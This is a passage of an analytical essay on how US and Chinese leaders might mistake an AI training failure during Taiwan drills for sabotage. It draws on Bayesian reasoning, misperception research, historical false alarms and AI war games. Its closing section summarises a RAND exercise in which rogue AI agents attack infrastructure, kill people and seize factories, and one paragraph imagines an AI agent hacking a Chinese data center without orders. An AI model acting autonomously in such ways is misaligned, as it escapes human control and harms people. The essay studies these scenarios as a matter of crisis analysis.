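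So an overlap is weak evidence of a connection. A president may still find it striking, because the president sees one alarming week and not the exercises that passed without incident.

### Bayes' rule and the failed training run

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change a probability when new evidence arrives. It starts from a prior, the probability before the evidence. The evidence then has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another. The calculation is easiest with odds:

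odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that in calm times sabotage causes 0.5 percent of the training failures serious enough to reach the White House. A Taiwan crisis gives China a stronger motive, so an adviser raises the prior probability of sabotage to 5 percent. Twelve hours after a failure, the engineers still have no explanation. Suppose that would be true after 90 percent of sabotage operations but only 20 percent of accidents. The likelihood ratio is then 90/20, or 4.5.

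A prior of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.5 gives 0.237, which is a probability of about 19 percent. The same sum in whole numbers may be easier to follow:

- Out of 1,000 serious failures during crises, 50 are sabotage and 950 are accidents.
- After 12 hours, 45 of the 50 and 190 of the 950 remain unexplained.
- Sabotage therefore accounts for 45 of the 235 unexplained failures, or 19 percent.

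In calm times, the same evidence would put the probability of sabotage at about 2 percent. In the crisis it is 19 percent, so an accident is still about four times as likely. Whether 19 percent is enough to act on depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm compared with ignoring real sabotage.

The 19 percent figure is also slightly higher than the probability that the failure is connected to the crisis, because it includes sabotage by criminals, disgruntled employees and spies who would have struck anyway. They account for half a percentage point of the 5 percent prior, or a tenth of it, and so for about 2 of the 19 points. On these assumptions, the chance of crisis-related sabotage is about 17 percent.

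The likelihood ratio is as open to doubt as the prior. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide on the afternoon of November 13, 2026. A day later its head, Bryan Bedford, still could not say whether the installation, the configuration or the router itself was at fault, according to The Tribune's *Don't believe so*. If half of all serious accidents stay unexplained for 12 hours, the ratio drops from 4.5 to 1.8, and the probability of sabotage falls from 19 percent to about 9 percent.

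### Counting the exercise twice

The adviser has already accounted for the exercise by raising the prior from 0.5 to 5 percent. But the president, looking at a map of Chinese ships, may think the exercise makes sabotage ten times as likely. Multiplying the odds by 10 would count the exercise twice and raise the probability from 19 percent to about 70 percent.

The president has used the same fact twice. Moving the prior from 0.5 to 5 percent already multiplied the odds by about 10. Starting with the calm-time prior and multiplying the odds once for the exercise and once for the missing explanation would have given about 18 percent, almost the same as the adviser's answer.

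The error is easy to make because the two steps may happen in different offices. An intelligence agency that writes "we put the chance of sabotage at one in five" should add that this estimate already accounts for the drills.

| Prior, with the exercise already counted | After 12 hours without an explanation | After counting the exercise again |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 31% |
| 2% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 19% | 70% |
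| 10% | 33% | 83% |
| 20% | 53% | 92% |

Advisers could reasonably disagree about any of these priors. But with a prior of 5 percent, counting the exercise twice causes a larger error than starting with a prior four times too high, which would produce an estimate of 53 percent.

New information about the exercise can still change the estimate. If Taiwan reports that evening that the PLA is recalling reservists, a coordinated attack becomes more likely, because the adviser did not know about the recall when setting the prior. Another photograph of the same ships would not change the estimate, because the adviser already knew about them.

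### What the calculation leaves out

A saboteur can choose when to strike. Chinese planners might want a failure to coincide with an exercise because the Americans would be distracted, or because an accident would seem plausible in a busy week. Or they might avoid the exercise because everyone would suspect them. A third party who wanted China to be blamed would prefer to strike then for the same reason. The increase from 0.5 to 5 percent has to account for all these possibilities, and nobody knows whether it is the right size.

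Crises also make people look harder for trouble. A laboratory that would normally restart a failed job without telling anyone may call the White House if Chinese ships are on the news. Suppose ten times as many ordinary failures reach the president during a crisis, while the number of sabotage cases reaching the president stays the same. The odds that any one reported failure is sabotage then fall by a factor of ten. This cancels almost all of the crisis's effect, and the probability drops from 19 percent back to about 2 percent.

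Something like this probably happened in November 2026, when a run of American outages made people afraid of a cyberattack. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) listed sign-in problems with the Marriott app alongside the grounding of the country's flights. It also included problems at Apple that a few thousand of the company's hundreds of millions of users had reported. The Marriott and Apple problems might have received little attention in a quieter month.

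The prior is the hardest part to estimate, because there is no long record of attacks on training runs and figures for other computer systems disagree. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites a report by Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells security and monitoring software, which attributes about 30 percent of companies' downtime to cybersecurity. Using that as the prior would put the chance of sabotage at 66 percent. But Splunk's figure covers every kind of downtime at large companies and presumably includes much ordinary crime. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) gives software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems as the main causes of the year's biggest cloud outages. An adviser should present a range of priors and say which group of past failures each one comes from.

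### AI news and outages during two Chinese exercises

On December 29, 2025, the day Justice Mission 2025 began, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. As part of its plan for the exercise, the PLA released a short AI-made film about joint operations against Taiwanese independence, which The Maritime Executive reproduced. Officials in Beijing, Taipei and Washington discussed the drills in terms of Taiwan's status, arms sales and Japan, and none of them mentioned Meta or any other AI company in their reported statements.

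The drills of November 2026 overlapped with far more AI releases and outages. TecAdmin gives the dates of the main releases, and ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) adds Meta's. ABC News and Kerravala's *Six days, six outages* (2026) are the main sources for the outages and their stated causes.

| Date in November 2026 | AI releases | Outages and their stated causes |
|---|---|---|
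| 9 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; Meta's Muse Ember | |
| 10 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | |
| 12 | Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Microsoft 365, for about a day: a software bug dating from July |
| 13 | | FAA: data overloaded an old system during work on its lines; Workday: an unintended link between backup and live databases |
| 16 | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | JPMorgan Chase: a software bug; United Airlines: a "technology issue" |
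| 17 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Apple: an internal update; National Security Agency (NSA): routine maintenance; Marriott: a technical issue |
| 18 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | |

How many of these outages fell "during the drills" depends on when the drills began and ended, and China never announced them. If the drills were the massing of more than 100 vessels in early November, all the outages came afterward. About 70 vessels were still operating on November 13, so a slightly longer period includes the Microsoft and FAA outages. Taiwanese officials also analyzed the carrier group's movements from the middle of October, according to UA.News. Starting then would add a power failure at a Google data center in London on October 20. Analysts should set the dates of an exercise before they look for coincidences, because otherwise they can choose dates that include whatever outages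 they find.

During the Microsoft outage, OpenAI and Anthropic reported problems with the software that links their products to Microsoft's, according to Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026). An intelligence analyst could truthfully have written that a failure had affected America's two leading AI companies while dozens of Chinese ships were at sea, and a reader would probably have taken the failure for an attack.

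American officials publicly rejected that conclusion. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, saw no sign of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, and Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that the outages were linked or hostile, according to Rediff's *Microsoft, FAA, bank outages unrelated, no hostile actor involved* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, also saw no indication of attacks. The Taiwanese officials who described the naval drills to Reuters did not mention the outages. Commentators made the connection with China. *Saber-Rattling, Or Coincidence?* (Blakley and Blakley, 2026) points to Chinese-made equipment and to the timing, just before the summit in Shenzhen.

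They also quoted a line from Ian Fleming, the creator of James Bond, in which a third coincidence is "enemy action". This rule doesn't account for how many coincidences chance would produce. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said that if the outages were a coincidence, it was "like the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" (Financial Express, *America’s week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours*). Stuart Madnick, an MIT professor who stressed that he had no inside information, told Jones (2026), in *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day*, that it was a "highly unlikely sequence of events". It may have been, but a low probability under chance matters only relative to the probability under an attack, and it isn't obvious why an attacker would disable hotel sign-ins and email and leave so many defects that the companies could trace to their own work.

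Some of the official reasoning was also weak. Trump argued on the first day that an attack on the FAA was unlikely because no group had claimed responsibility, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says ageing aviation system likely behind FAA ground stop, not cyberattack*. A state that secretly sabotaged the system would not claim responsibility either, so the likelihood ratio of silence is close to 1. Clayton had a stronger argument. He said his agencies knew the signs of a coordinated attack and had searched for them. If an attack would usually leave such signs, their absence is evidence against one.

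Hours after the FAA failure, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was "not ruling out anything". He later told Fox News that he could say with "98% certainty" that this was not a cyberattack, according to Rebel News' *Rubio says there is no evidence a week of outages at Microsoft*, and told CNBC that he could say "with complete certainty" that the country was not under attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *Marco Rubio Says 'Zero Evidence' Recent US Tech Outages Are Linked*. Under Bayes' rule, someone who is 98 percent certain there was no attack would move to even odds after seeing evidence 49 times as likely with an attack as without one, while no evidence would change the view of someone who is completely certain.

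Clayton and Rubio also disagreed slightly about whether the outages were connected. Rubio said they were unrelated, while Clayton suggested a common cause: AI tools were finding security flaws faster, so many institutions were installing fixes at once, and some systems did not come back as expected. If he was right, the six outages should not be counted as independent reasons to suspect an attacker. But his explanation fits only some of the cases. Microsoft's bug was four months old, and the FAA's contractor was replacing copper lines with fiber. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) offers a more modest explanation, that separate failures did unusual damage because so many organizations now depend on the same few systems.

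As of November 18, no published investigation had tested the official explanations, and the FBI was still helping to review the FAA failure, according to The Rio Times' *Rubio Sees No Evidence of US Outage Hack* (2026). Evidence of an intruder at the FAA would greatly raise the probability of an attack there. It would be much weaker evidence of attacks on Microsoft or the banks, and investigators would still need separate evidence to connect the intruder to the Chinese ships.

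## Why leaders tend to see a plan in a coincidence

A president can understand how likely a coincidence is and still feel certain that a failed training run and a Chinese military exercise are connected. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 about why such feelings are hard to change. In a chapter on hindsight, he compares mental biases to optical illusions, which still look real after someone has explained them.

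In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the American political scientist Robert Jervis proposed 14 hypotheses about how governments misread each other. He developed the subject in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Several of his claims apply directly to the imagined crisis over Taiwan.

### Fitting evidence to expectations

Jervis first claims that leaders fit new information into beliefs they already hold, more so when the evidence is ambiguous and when they are confident in the belief. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, including some in the wrong color, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognize the odd cards and at first sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Once they had identified one odd card, they spotted others much faster.

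Suppose a Chinese laboratory claims a breakthrough on the second day of the drills. There is no agreed test for AGI, so the evidence would be very ambiguous. An American official who already suspects a secret Chinese program will find the claim believable, while one who thinks AI companies always exaggerate will dismiss it, perhaps after reading the same technical report. DeepSeek's R1 surprised some officials in 2025 and may have led them to expect more Chinese advances. They would now recognize a real one sooner, but they might also see one that isn't there.

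Jervis did not think it was necessarily irrational to fit new evidence to existing beliefs. Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both interpreted each Nazi action according to what they already believed about Hitler, and Churchill was right because his belief was more accurate. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande saw that a star seemed to have moved, assumed he had made a mistake, and so missed a chance to discover Neptune. But an astronomer who investigated every strange reading would achieve very little. A president also has to start from some view of what China is likely to do.

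Leaders can see a plan in a coincidence when they count evidence that fits two explanations as proof of one. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving toward Norway. They expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic, but the early part of the route fitted both that and Germany's real plan, which was to invade Norway. An unexplained halt in an AI training run could likewise result from either a fault or sabotage. *Book Review Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, published on the Australian Army website The Cove, summarizes Jervis's 1976 argument that people do not ordinarily examine their basic beliefs until a shock forces them to. In a crisis, leaders may have only a few hours to do so before they must decide how to act.

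### Why a rival looks more organized than it is

Jervis also argues that governments see a rival's behavior as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Officials know how much bargaining and confusion went into their own policies, but they see only the result of another government's. In the late 1880s, provocations by American and German agents in Samoa made it harder for their governments to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government tended to assume the other's agents were following orders.

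In the case of the failed training run, the PLA would have planned its exercise well in advance, while a covert attack on an American laboratory might be the work of a civilian intelligence service or its contractors. Scheduling the two for the same day would take coordination between organizations that keep secrets from each other. An American who says "China" did both has assumed this coordination without noticing. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake by seeing one policy behind the US computing restrictions of November 16, 2026, and OpenAI's new models the next day, although OpenAI was more likely thinking about its competitors.

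In the chapter *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (CIA, 1999), Heuer makes a similar point about foreign governments. He also writes that people need to impose order on their surroundings, so they often find causes for events that are accidental or random. For example, Londoners in the Second World War saw patterns in where German bombs fell and used them to decide where to live and when to take shelter.

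The statistician R. D. Clarke tested whether the flying bombs that hit south London had clustered. He divided part of the area into 576 equal squares. A total of 537 bombs had landed there, an average of 0.93 per square. The formula used earlier to estimate overlaps between outages and exercises also predicts how many squares should have received no bombs, one bomb, and so on if the bombs fell at random.

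| Bombs in a square | Squares expected by chance | Squares Clarke counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 227 | 229 |
| 1 | 211 | 211 |
| 2 | 99 | 93 |
| 3 | 31 | 35 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 1 |

Four or more bombs fell by chance in eight squares, and none fell in 229. People living in the eight squares could easily have believed that the Germans were aiming at them. Engineers whose computing cluster fails four times in one day, after a quiet week, may likewise conclude that a saboteur is responsible.

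### Assuming that the harm was the purpose

Jervis also hypothesizes that leaders who are hurt by a rival's action tend to believe the rival meant to hurt them. When the rival does what they want, they tend to exaggerate their own influence on the decision.

A Chinese cargo ship might drag its anchor across the seabed during the drills and cut the cables serving a large data center in Japan, taking the site offline for its American users. Because a Chinese ship caused the damage, officials in Washington could easily conclude that Beijing had wanted to hurt the United States, even though the captain may only have been careless. Such damage is sometimes deliberate. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court sentenced the Chinese captain of the *Hong Tai 58* to three years in prison for intentionally damaging a cable off Taiwan. But the finding that he acted intentionally did not prove that the Chinese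 government had told him to do it.

Leaders can also take too much credit when a crisis ends. If the United States raises its alert level on the second day and the Chinese ships go home on the third, American officials will probably think the alert worked, even if the PLA had planned to leave that day anyway. The officials would then be more willing to use an alert next time, when it might frighten a Chinese government that had planned only a drill.

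### Pearl Harbor and the difficulty of seeing a real attack

Leaders who become less suspicious may miss a real attack. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is about one that the Americans missed. She distinguished signals, the clues that point to a real danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information that surrounds them. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. The Americans intercepted and decoded the message. After the attack it looked like an obvious warning, but beforehand it was one of many Japanese requests for information about ships in various ports.

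Ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington warned General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. According to Wohlstetter, whom Jervis cites, Washington meant an attack from outside. Short was mainly worried about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could protect them. This made them easy targets for Japanese bombers. Officials in Washington also wrongly believed that Short had seen the decoded Japanese messages, which would have made the warning clearer.

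Short's mistake is an uncomfortable precedent for a president worried about sabotage at an AI laboratory. The failed training run might be a coincidence, and its worst effect might be to distract the White House from a blockade that the Chinese navy is openly preparing.

### November 5, 1956

According to a well-known story, four unrelated reports during the Suez crisis of 1956 looked like one Soviet plan. Egypt had taken over the Suez Canal from a company owned mainly by British and French shareholders. Israel attacked Egypt on October 29, and British and French troops landed on November 5. That same day, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent letters hinting that the Soviet Union might use rockets against Britain and France.

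The Week's *7 close calls in the nuclear age* gives the popular version of the story. On November 5, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) received four warnings that together suggested a large Soviet attack, but each soon turned out to have an innocent cause. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A series of misinterpretations* gives the usual explanations and says the mistake almost triggered nuclear strikes under a NATO plan. Maloney (2026), in *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, studied declassified intelligence and military records of the crisis, which only partly support this version.

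| Report | Usual innocent explanation | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Soviet MiG fighters over Syria | An escort for Syria's president | The president did have a Soviet escort on his trip to the Soviet Union, but Egypt had also flown its Soviet-made fighters to Syria for safety |
| A British bomber shot down over Syria | The bomber made an emergency landing | Syrian fighters really did shoot down a British Canberra, which was on a reconnaissance flight |
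| Unidentified aircraft over Turkey | A flock of swans | Maloney does not mention this report, although British forces on Cyprus detected a large unidentified jet |
| A Soviet fleet moving from the Black Sea to the Aegean | A routine exercise | The CIA's director said the Soviets were ready to make a show of force with ships from the Black Sea; Turkey denied that they had asked to pass through its straits |

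TIME's *The Middle East The Threat of War*, published that November, says the first alarm about MiGs in Syria faded within hours, when intelligence officers worked out that Egypt had moved its own aircraft. It says Israeli intelligence then reported that 24 MiGs with Russian crews had arrived. This was conceivable, because Syria had asked for Soviet forces that year (Even, 2016, *Two Squadrons and their Pilots*).

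The popular story has several weaknesses. NORAD did not exist until 1957. The loss of the British plane appears in President Eisenhower's intelligence bulletin of November 7, two days after the four reports supposedly came together. Alan Phillips, who includes the episode in his list of nuclear mishaps for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, admits that accounts differ in their details and says that where they do, he follows Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. Maloney mentions neither the swans nor officers considering the four reports together. His silence does not disprove the story, because some of the records remain secret and his main subject was bomber flights. But there is much stronger evidence that a series of alarming and partly false reports reached Washington over several days than that four coincidences nearly caused a nuclear war on November 5.

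Eisenhower was worried. He said that the Soviets were "scared and furious" and compared their state of mind with Hitler's last days. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, passed on a report, which Maloney does not confirm, that two "unmistakably Russian" planes had attacked British air facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed 13 steps to improve American readiness. Eisenhower approved 12 but held back the one that would have moved the nuclear bombers' refueling tankers to forward bases. General Nathan Twining, the head of the Air Force, told his commander in Europe to use "extreme caution" so as not to alarm other governments.

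Some events that autumn really were planned together, although two governments presented them as separate. Britain and France claimed to be stepping in to separate Israel and Egypt, but they had secretly arranged the attack on Egypt with Israel beforehand. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, publicly accused the United States of being part of the plot. It was not, and Eisenhower was pressing his allies to withdraw. An observer could have been wrong either by putting everything down to coincidence or by assuming that the United States was part of a single Western plan.

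American analysts may have made a similar mistake in September, when the Soviet armed forces canceled all leave. The CIA was watching the Suez crisis, so it took the order as a signal to Britain and France. Nobody seems to have connected it with Poland, where unrest was growing and Soviet troops moved on Warsaw the next month.

Later in November the superpowers really did signal with nuclear forces. More than 20 Soviet bombers flew toward the North Pole on November 19 and 20, and the Americans answered at the end of the month by flying 72 B-47s over the Atlantic and northern Canada. About half carried nuclear weapons, but most of these weapons lacked the cores needed for a nuclear explosion. No comparable Soviet flights followed, and Maloney concludes that Khrushchev had received the message. But he found nothing about it in Khrushchev's memoirs or tapes, and Britain and France had meanwhile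 announced that they would leave Egypt. Maloney may be right, but he is making the kind of inference Jervis warned about, crediting the American action with a result that might have come anyway.

### How institutions make suspicion stronger

Government departments can make a reasonable suspicion stronger than the evidence supports. In Washington, the people who follow AI laboratories and the people who track Chinese ships mostly work in different offices. An AI specialist knows that computing clusters often fail, but a Taiwan specialist may never have heard of one failing and may suspect China first. If both offices send the White House warnings influenced by the same Chinese military exercise, the president may treat the warnings as independent and count the exercise twice as evidence.

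Secrecy makes this worse. Jervis points out that officials who knew about American spy flights over the Soviet Union could understand Soviet complaints that puzzled their colleagues. Suppose a small American team had been breaking into the networks of Chinese laboratories. If a Chinese data center then failed and Beijing accused the United States of sabotage, most American officials would think Beijing had invented the grievance. The few who knew about the operation might not be allowed to correct them.

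Officials also have personal reasons to fear a missed attack more than a false alarm. Jervis writes that some parts of a government see it as their job to be suspicious, and that leaders often feel it is safer to treat a rival as hostile. After the 1973 war, an Israeli commission of inquiry called for the removal of both Elazar, the chief of staff, and Zeira, the head of military intelligence. Neither had lost his job over Elazar's expensive false alarm in May 1973. But too many false alarms destroy a commander's credibility. Jervis adds that excess suspicion might be worthwhile if trusting an enemy would do far more damage than quarreling with a state that meant no harm. For the United States in a Taiwan crisis, a quarrel could itself become a war with a nuclear power, so excess suspicion seems harder to justify.

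Private companies hold much of the evidence about an AI failure. A company might hide a failed training run from its investors, or prefer to blame a foreign attack because that is less embarrassing than admitting its own mistake. It may also have the answer without realizing it, as OpenAI did at first after the Hugging Face intrusion. A president who asks the company on the first evening what happened may therefore get a cautious statement from its lawyers or an engineer's first guess.

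Statements from a rival's foreign ministry are also little help in telling a coincidence from a plan. Governments tend to treat them as the position of the whole government, according to Jervis, but Germany and Japan sometimes misled their own ambassadors before and during the Second World War. If a Chinese diplomat denied that China had interfered with an American laboratory, the diplomat might be sincere but uninformed.

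### Bad news and suspicion in Beijing

Chinese officials may delay reporting bad news because they fear being punished for it. In early April 2003, the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases of SARS, a dangerous new lung disease. On April 20, the government admitted to 339 cases and removed him and the city's mayor from their party posts. No public record shows how quickly a failure at a Chinese AI laboratory would reach Xi Jinping. But a leader who had heard for months that the work was going well, and then learned of several failures in one day, could understandably suspect sabotage.

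Chinese leaders have also faced an American accident that looked deliberate. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA said its officers had mistaken the building for a nearby Yugoslav military supply agency, and that its databases had not shown the embassy's current address. The Chinese government found this hard to believe, because the United States had the best spy satellites in the world and China opposed the war. Some European journalists later reported the strike had been intentional, which the United States denied.

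The American explanation for the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, that the CIA had relied on outdated maps, depended on Beijing believing that the CIA could be incompetent. Washington might have to ask Beijing to believe something similar during an AI crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese data center while the PLA was exercising around Taiwan, Chinese leaders might find the claim that it acted without orders about as hard to believe as the explanation about the maps.

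Chinese writing on crises treats them as problems to manage as well as plots or opportunities. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston reviewed this literature in 2016 and found that Chinese specialists recommend much the same things as Western ones, including limited aims and good communication with the other side. But he saw a conflict between this advice and PLA doctrine, which emphasizes seizing the initiative early. In a crisis, specialists may therefore advise patience while commanders urge Xi to act before the Americans do.

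### Why wars may rarely begin by accident

These biases may well matter less than they seem to. None of the known nuclear false alarms led to nuclear war. Eisenhower held back his tankers in 1956, and the bomber crews of 1961 waited on the ground while a plane near Thule checked whether the radar station was still there. Specialists still argue about how frightened Soviet leaders were in 1983, but no one launched an attack. People who could have acted on a mistaken belief generally wanted more evidence first.

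The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that governments go to war by choice, though the war's length and cost may surprise them. In his view, wars usually start when two sides disagree about which is stronger and both expect to do better by fighting than by giving way. Another historian, Marc Trachtenberg, has challenged the best-known example of an accidental war, World War I. He argues that European leaders understood that general mobilization would lead to war, and did not simply lose control of their armies' timetables.

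Even Jervis doubted how much misperception explains. According to adambrown.info's *War and Misperception*, a set of study notes on one of his later articles, he thought the Second World War would still have happened if leaders had judged one another correctly, though Britain and France would have fought sooner and Hitler would have fought more cleverly. A spiral of mutual suspicion may also be a symptom of a real conflict. On this view, the United States and China might go to war because they want incompatible things for Taiwan, and a failed training run would affect only when the war started.

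The nuclear record is hard to interpret because decades without nuclear war are consistent with very different levels of risk. *When the world didn't end*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, quotes a researcher who thinks that near misses are a regular feature of nuclear arsenals rather than freak accidents. It also gives Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate that the yearly chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban one is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. At the lower rate, the chance of getting through 75 years without such a war is about 98.5 percent. At the higher rate, which is 25 times the lower one, it is still about 69 percent.

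Counting false alarms also leaves the risk uncertain. If each serious alarm had a 5 percent chance of causing a war, and the alarms were independent, the chance of getting through 20 of them without a war would be about 36 percent (0.95 to the power of 20). So the record rules out a very high risk per alarm, but the risk could still be high enough to frighten most people.

Conventional forces have acted on false alarms. On August 4, 1964, two days after a real North Vietnamese attack on an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, the crews of two US ships reported a second one. The night was dark, the instruments gave confusing readings, and the crews expected an attack. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day, and Congress then passed a resolution that President Lyndon Johnson used to widen the war. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded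 that there had been no second attack. Blainey's supporters could fairly reply that Johnson's advisers had been discussing such bombing for months, so the false report only gave them an opportunity to carry it out.

In January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defense unit expecting retaliation shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. The crisis did not become a war, but the shootdown shows that soldiers may act on a mistaken belief even while national leaders are trying to calm things down.

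### Whether the nuclear record applies to AI

The research organization RAND and Perry World House, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on whether a race to AGI would make war more likely. The contributors disagree in ways that help to test how far the nuclear record applies to AGI.

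James Fearon gives the most reassuring answer, arguing that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defense against them. He says the task is too complex, the attacker could never test its plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, the fear of nuclear war that made Eisenhower and other leaders cautious in 1956 would give the same reason for caution to an American president who suspected sabotage during an AI crisis.

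Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not the belief is true. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Blainey thought that wars start when governments disagree about their relative strength, and a claimed AI breakthrough could cause that disagreement overnight. A Chinese leader who believed an exaggerated American claim might decide to act over Taiwan while he still could, so even a deliberate war could result from a misperception.

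Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's abilities. She concludes that faster and more open development could be safer because it would end the uncertainty sooner, though she thinks states have ways to manage the risks in the meantime. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. When it comes to misreading a training failure, Kreps's argument works only if faster development is also more open, because two secret programs racing each other would produce more failures that outsiders could not explain.

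A false AI alarm could also take longer to disprove than a false nuclear one. Leaders would learn that a missile warning was false within about half an hour, because no missiles would land. A suspicion of sabotage might last for weeks, and an investigation might never disprove it. Leaders would at least have more time to respond, since a broken computing cluster does not force a president to act before warheads arrive. But the suspicion could still be influencing their decisions when the next unexplained failure happened.

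The consequences of acting on a mistake also differ. Launching nuclear weapons in error could destroy the country that launched them, so leaders have a strong reason to wait. A covert cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory would look much less dangerous, and a president might approve one on evidence far too weak to justify a missile strike. Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may stay hidden, which makes them harder to deter by threatening punishment. The nuclear record therefore gives reasonable grounds to hope that a failed training run would not lead directly to nuclear war. It is a much weaker guide to whether leaders would hold back from smaller acts of retaliation, which their rivals would then have to interpret while the ships were still off Taiwan.

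## What players did in simulated AI and Taiwan crises

No government has yet had to decide in public whether a failed AI training run was an attack while Chinese forces were holding drills around Taiwan. The nearest thing to evidence about how officials would behave comes from tabletop exercises, in which people playing officials discuss a scripted crisis and decide how to respond. Researchers have run several about AI emergencies and several about a war over Taiwan, and a few involve both AI and Taiwan.

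### What an exercise can and cannot show

Exercises are good at showing which questions people ask first and which beliefs their choices depend on. If players want to move warships when they blame China but telephone Beijing when they blame a runaway program, a real president would need to know which was responsible before doing either. Rich Girven of RAND wrote in late 2025 that RAND had run nine AI scenarios, with names such as Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player-hours. He said the goal was preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the number of runs has since reached the hundreds.

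Exercises are bad at showing how likely an outcome is. In one set of war games about Taiwan, twelve games reached a point where China's invasion was failing, and in seven of them the team playing China recommended using nuclear weapons. Three of those seven ended in a global catastrophe, and two ended with the American team withdrawing. The report on the games, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), warns that nobody can infer a probability from them, so seven out of twelve does not mean a 58 percent chance of nuclear use. Even if the twelve games had been a random sample of real crises, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 28 to 85 percent. They were nothing like a random sample, because the designers chose the starting position and the players who recommended a nuclear strike knew they would not face its consequences.

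The Heritage Foundation (2026) reported on Azure Dragon, a 2025 exercise in which 15 academics, military officers, congressional staff members and think-tank experts played out a nuclear conflict between the United States and China. Its main conclusion was that a limited nuclear war could grow out of a conventional one over Taiwan. Even a single game can support a claim that something *could* happen, since it only has to produce one believable path.

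Players also know that somebody designed the crisis. In the earlier calculation, 12 hours without an explanation raised the estimated chance of sabotage from 5 to 19 percent. A player might reason that organizers would not gather a dozen experts to discuss an ordinary pump failure, and so start from 80 percent. The same 12 hours would then raise the estimate to about 95 percent. So players who quickly conclude that they are under attack may be judging the exercise correctly, but their suspicion is a poor guide to how suspicious they would be at work.

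### Whom players blamed in Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a cyberattack with no obvious culprit. Players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each two-hour run had two turns.

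In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a fictional intelligence report described similar attacks around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew why.

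What the players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move quickly to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| AI agents that nobody controls | Lock down networks to stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner, needed at once |

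The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely against a runaway AI. In this scenario, a president who had guessed in the first turn that China was responsible would have spent a week threatening a government whose help would soon be vital.

RAND's outline of the scenario includes no Chinese military exercise or other event near Taiwan. The players who considered China responsible brought Taiwan in themselves. This may have been sensible, because a government willing to kill Americans with a cyberattack would presumably have some larger purpose. But they were also doing what Jervis described, treating one hostile act as part of a coordinated plan. If experienced people can connect an AI incident with Taiwan without any such event, they would probably do so faster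 with a hundred Chinese vessels near the island.

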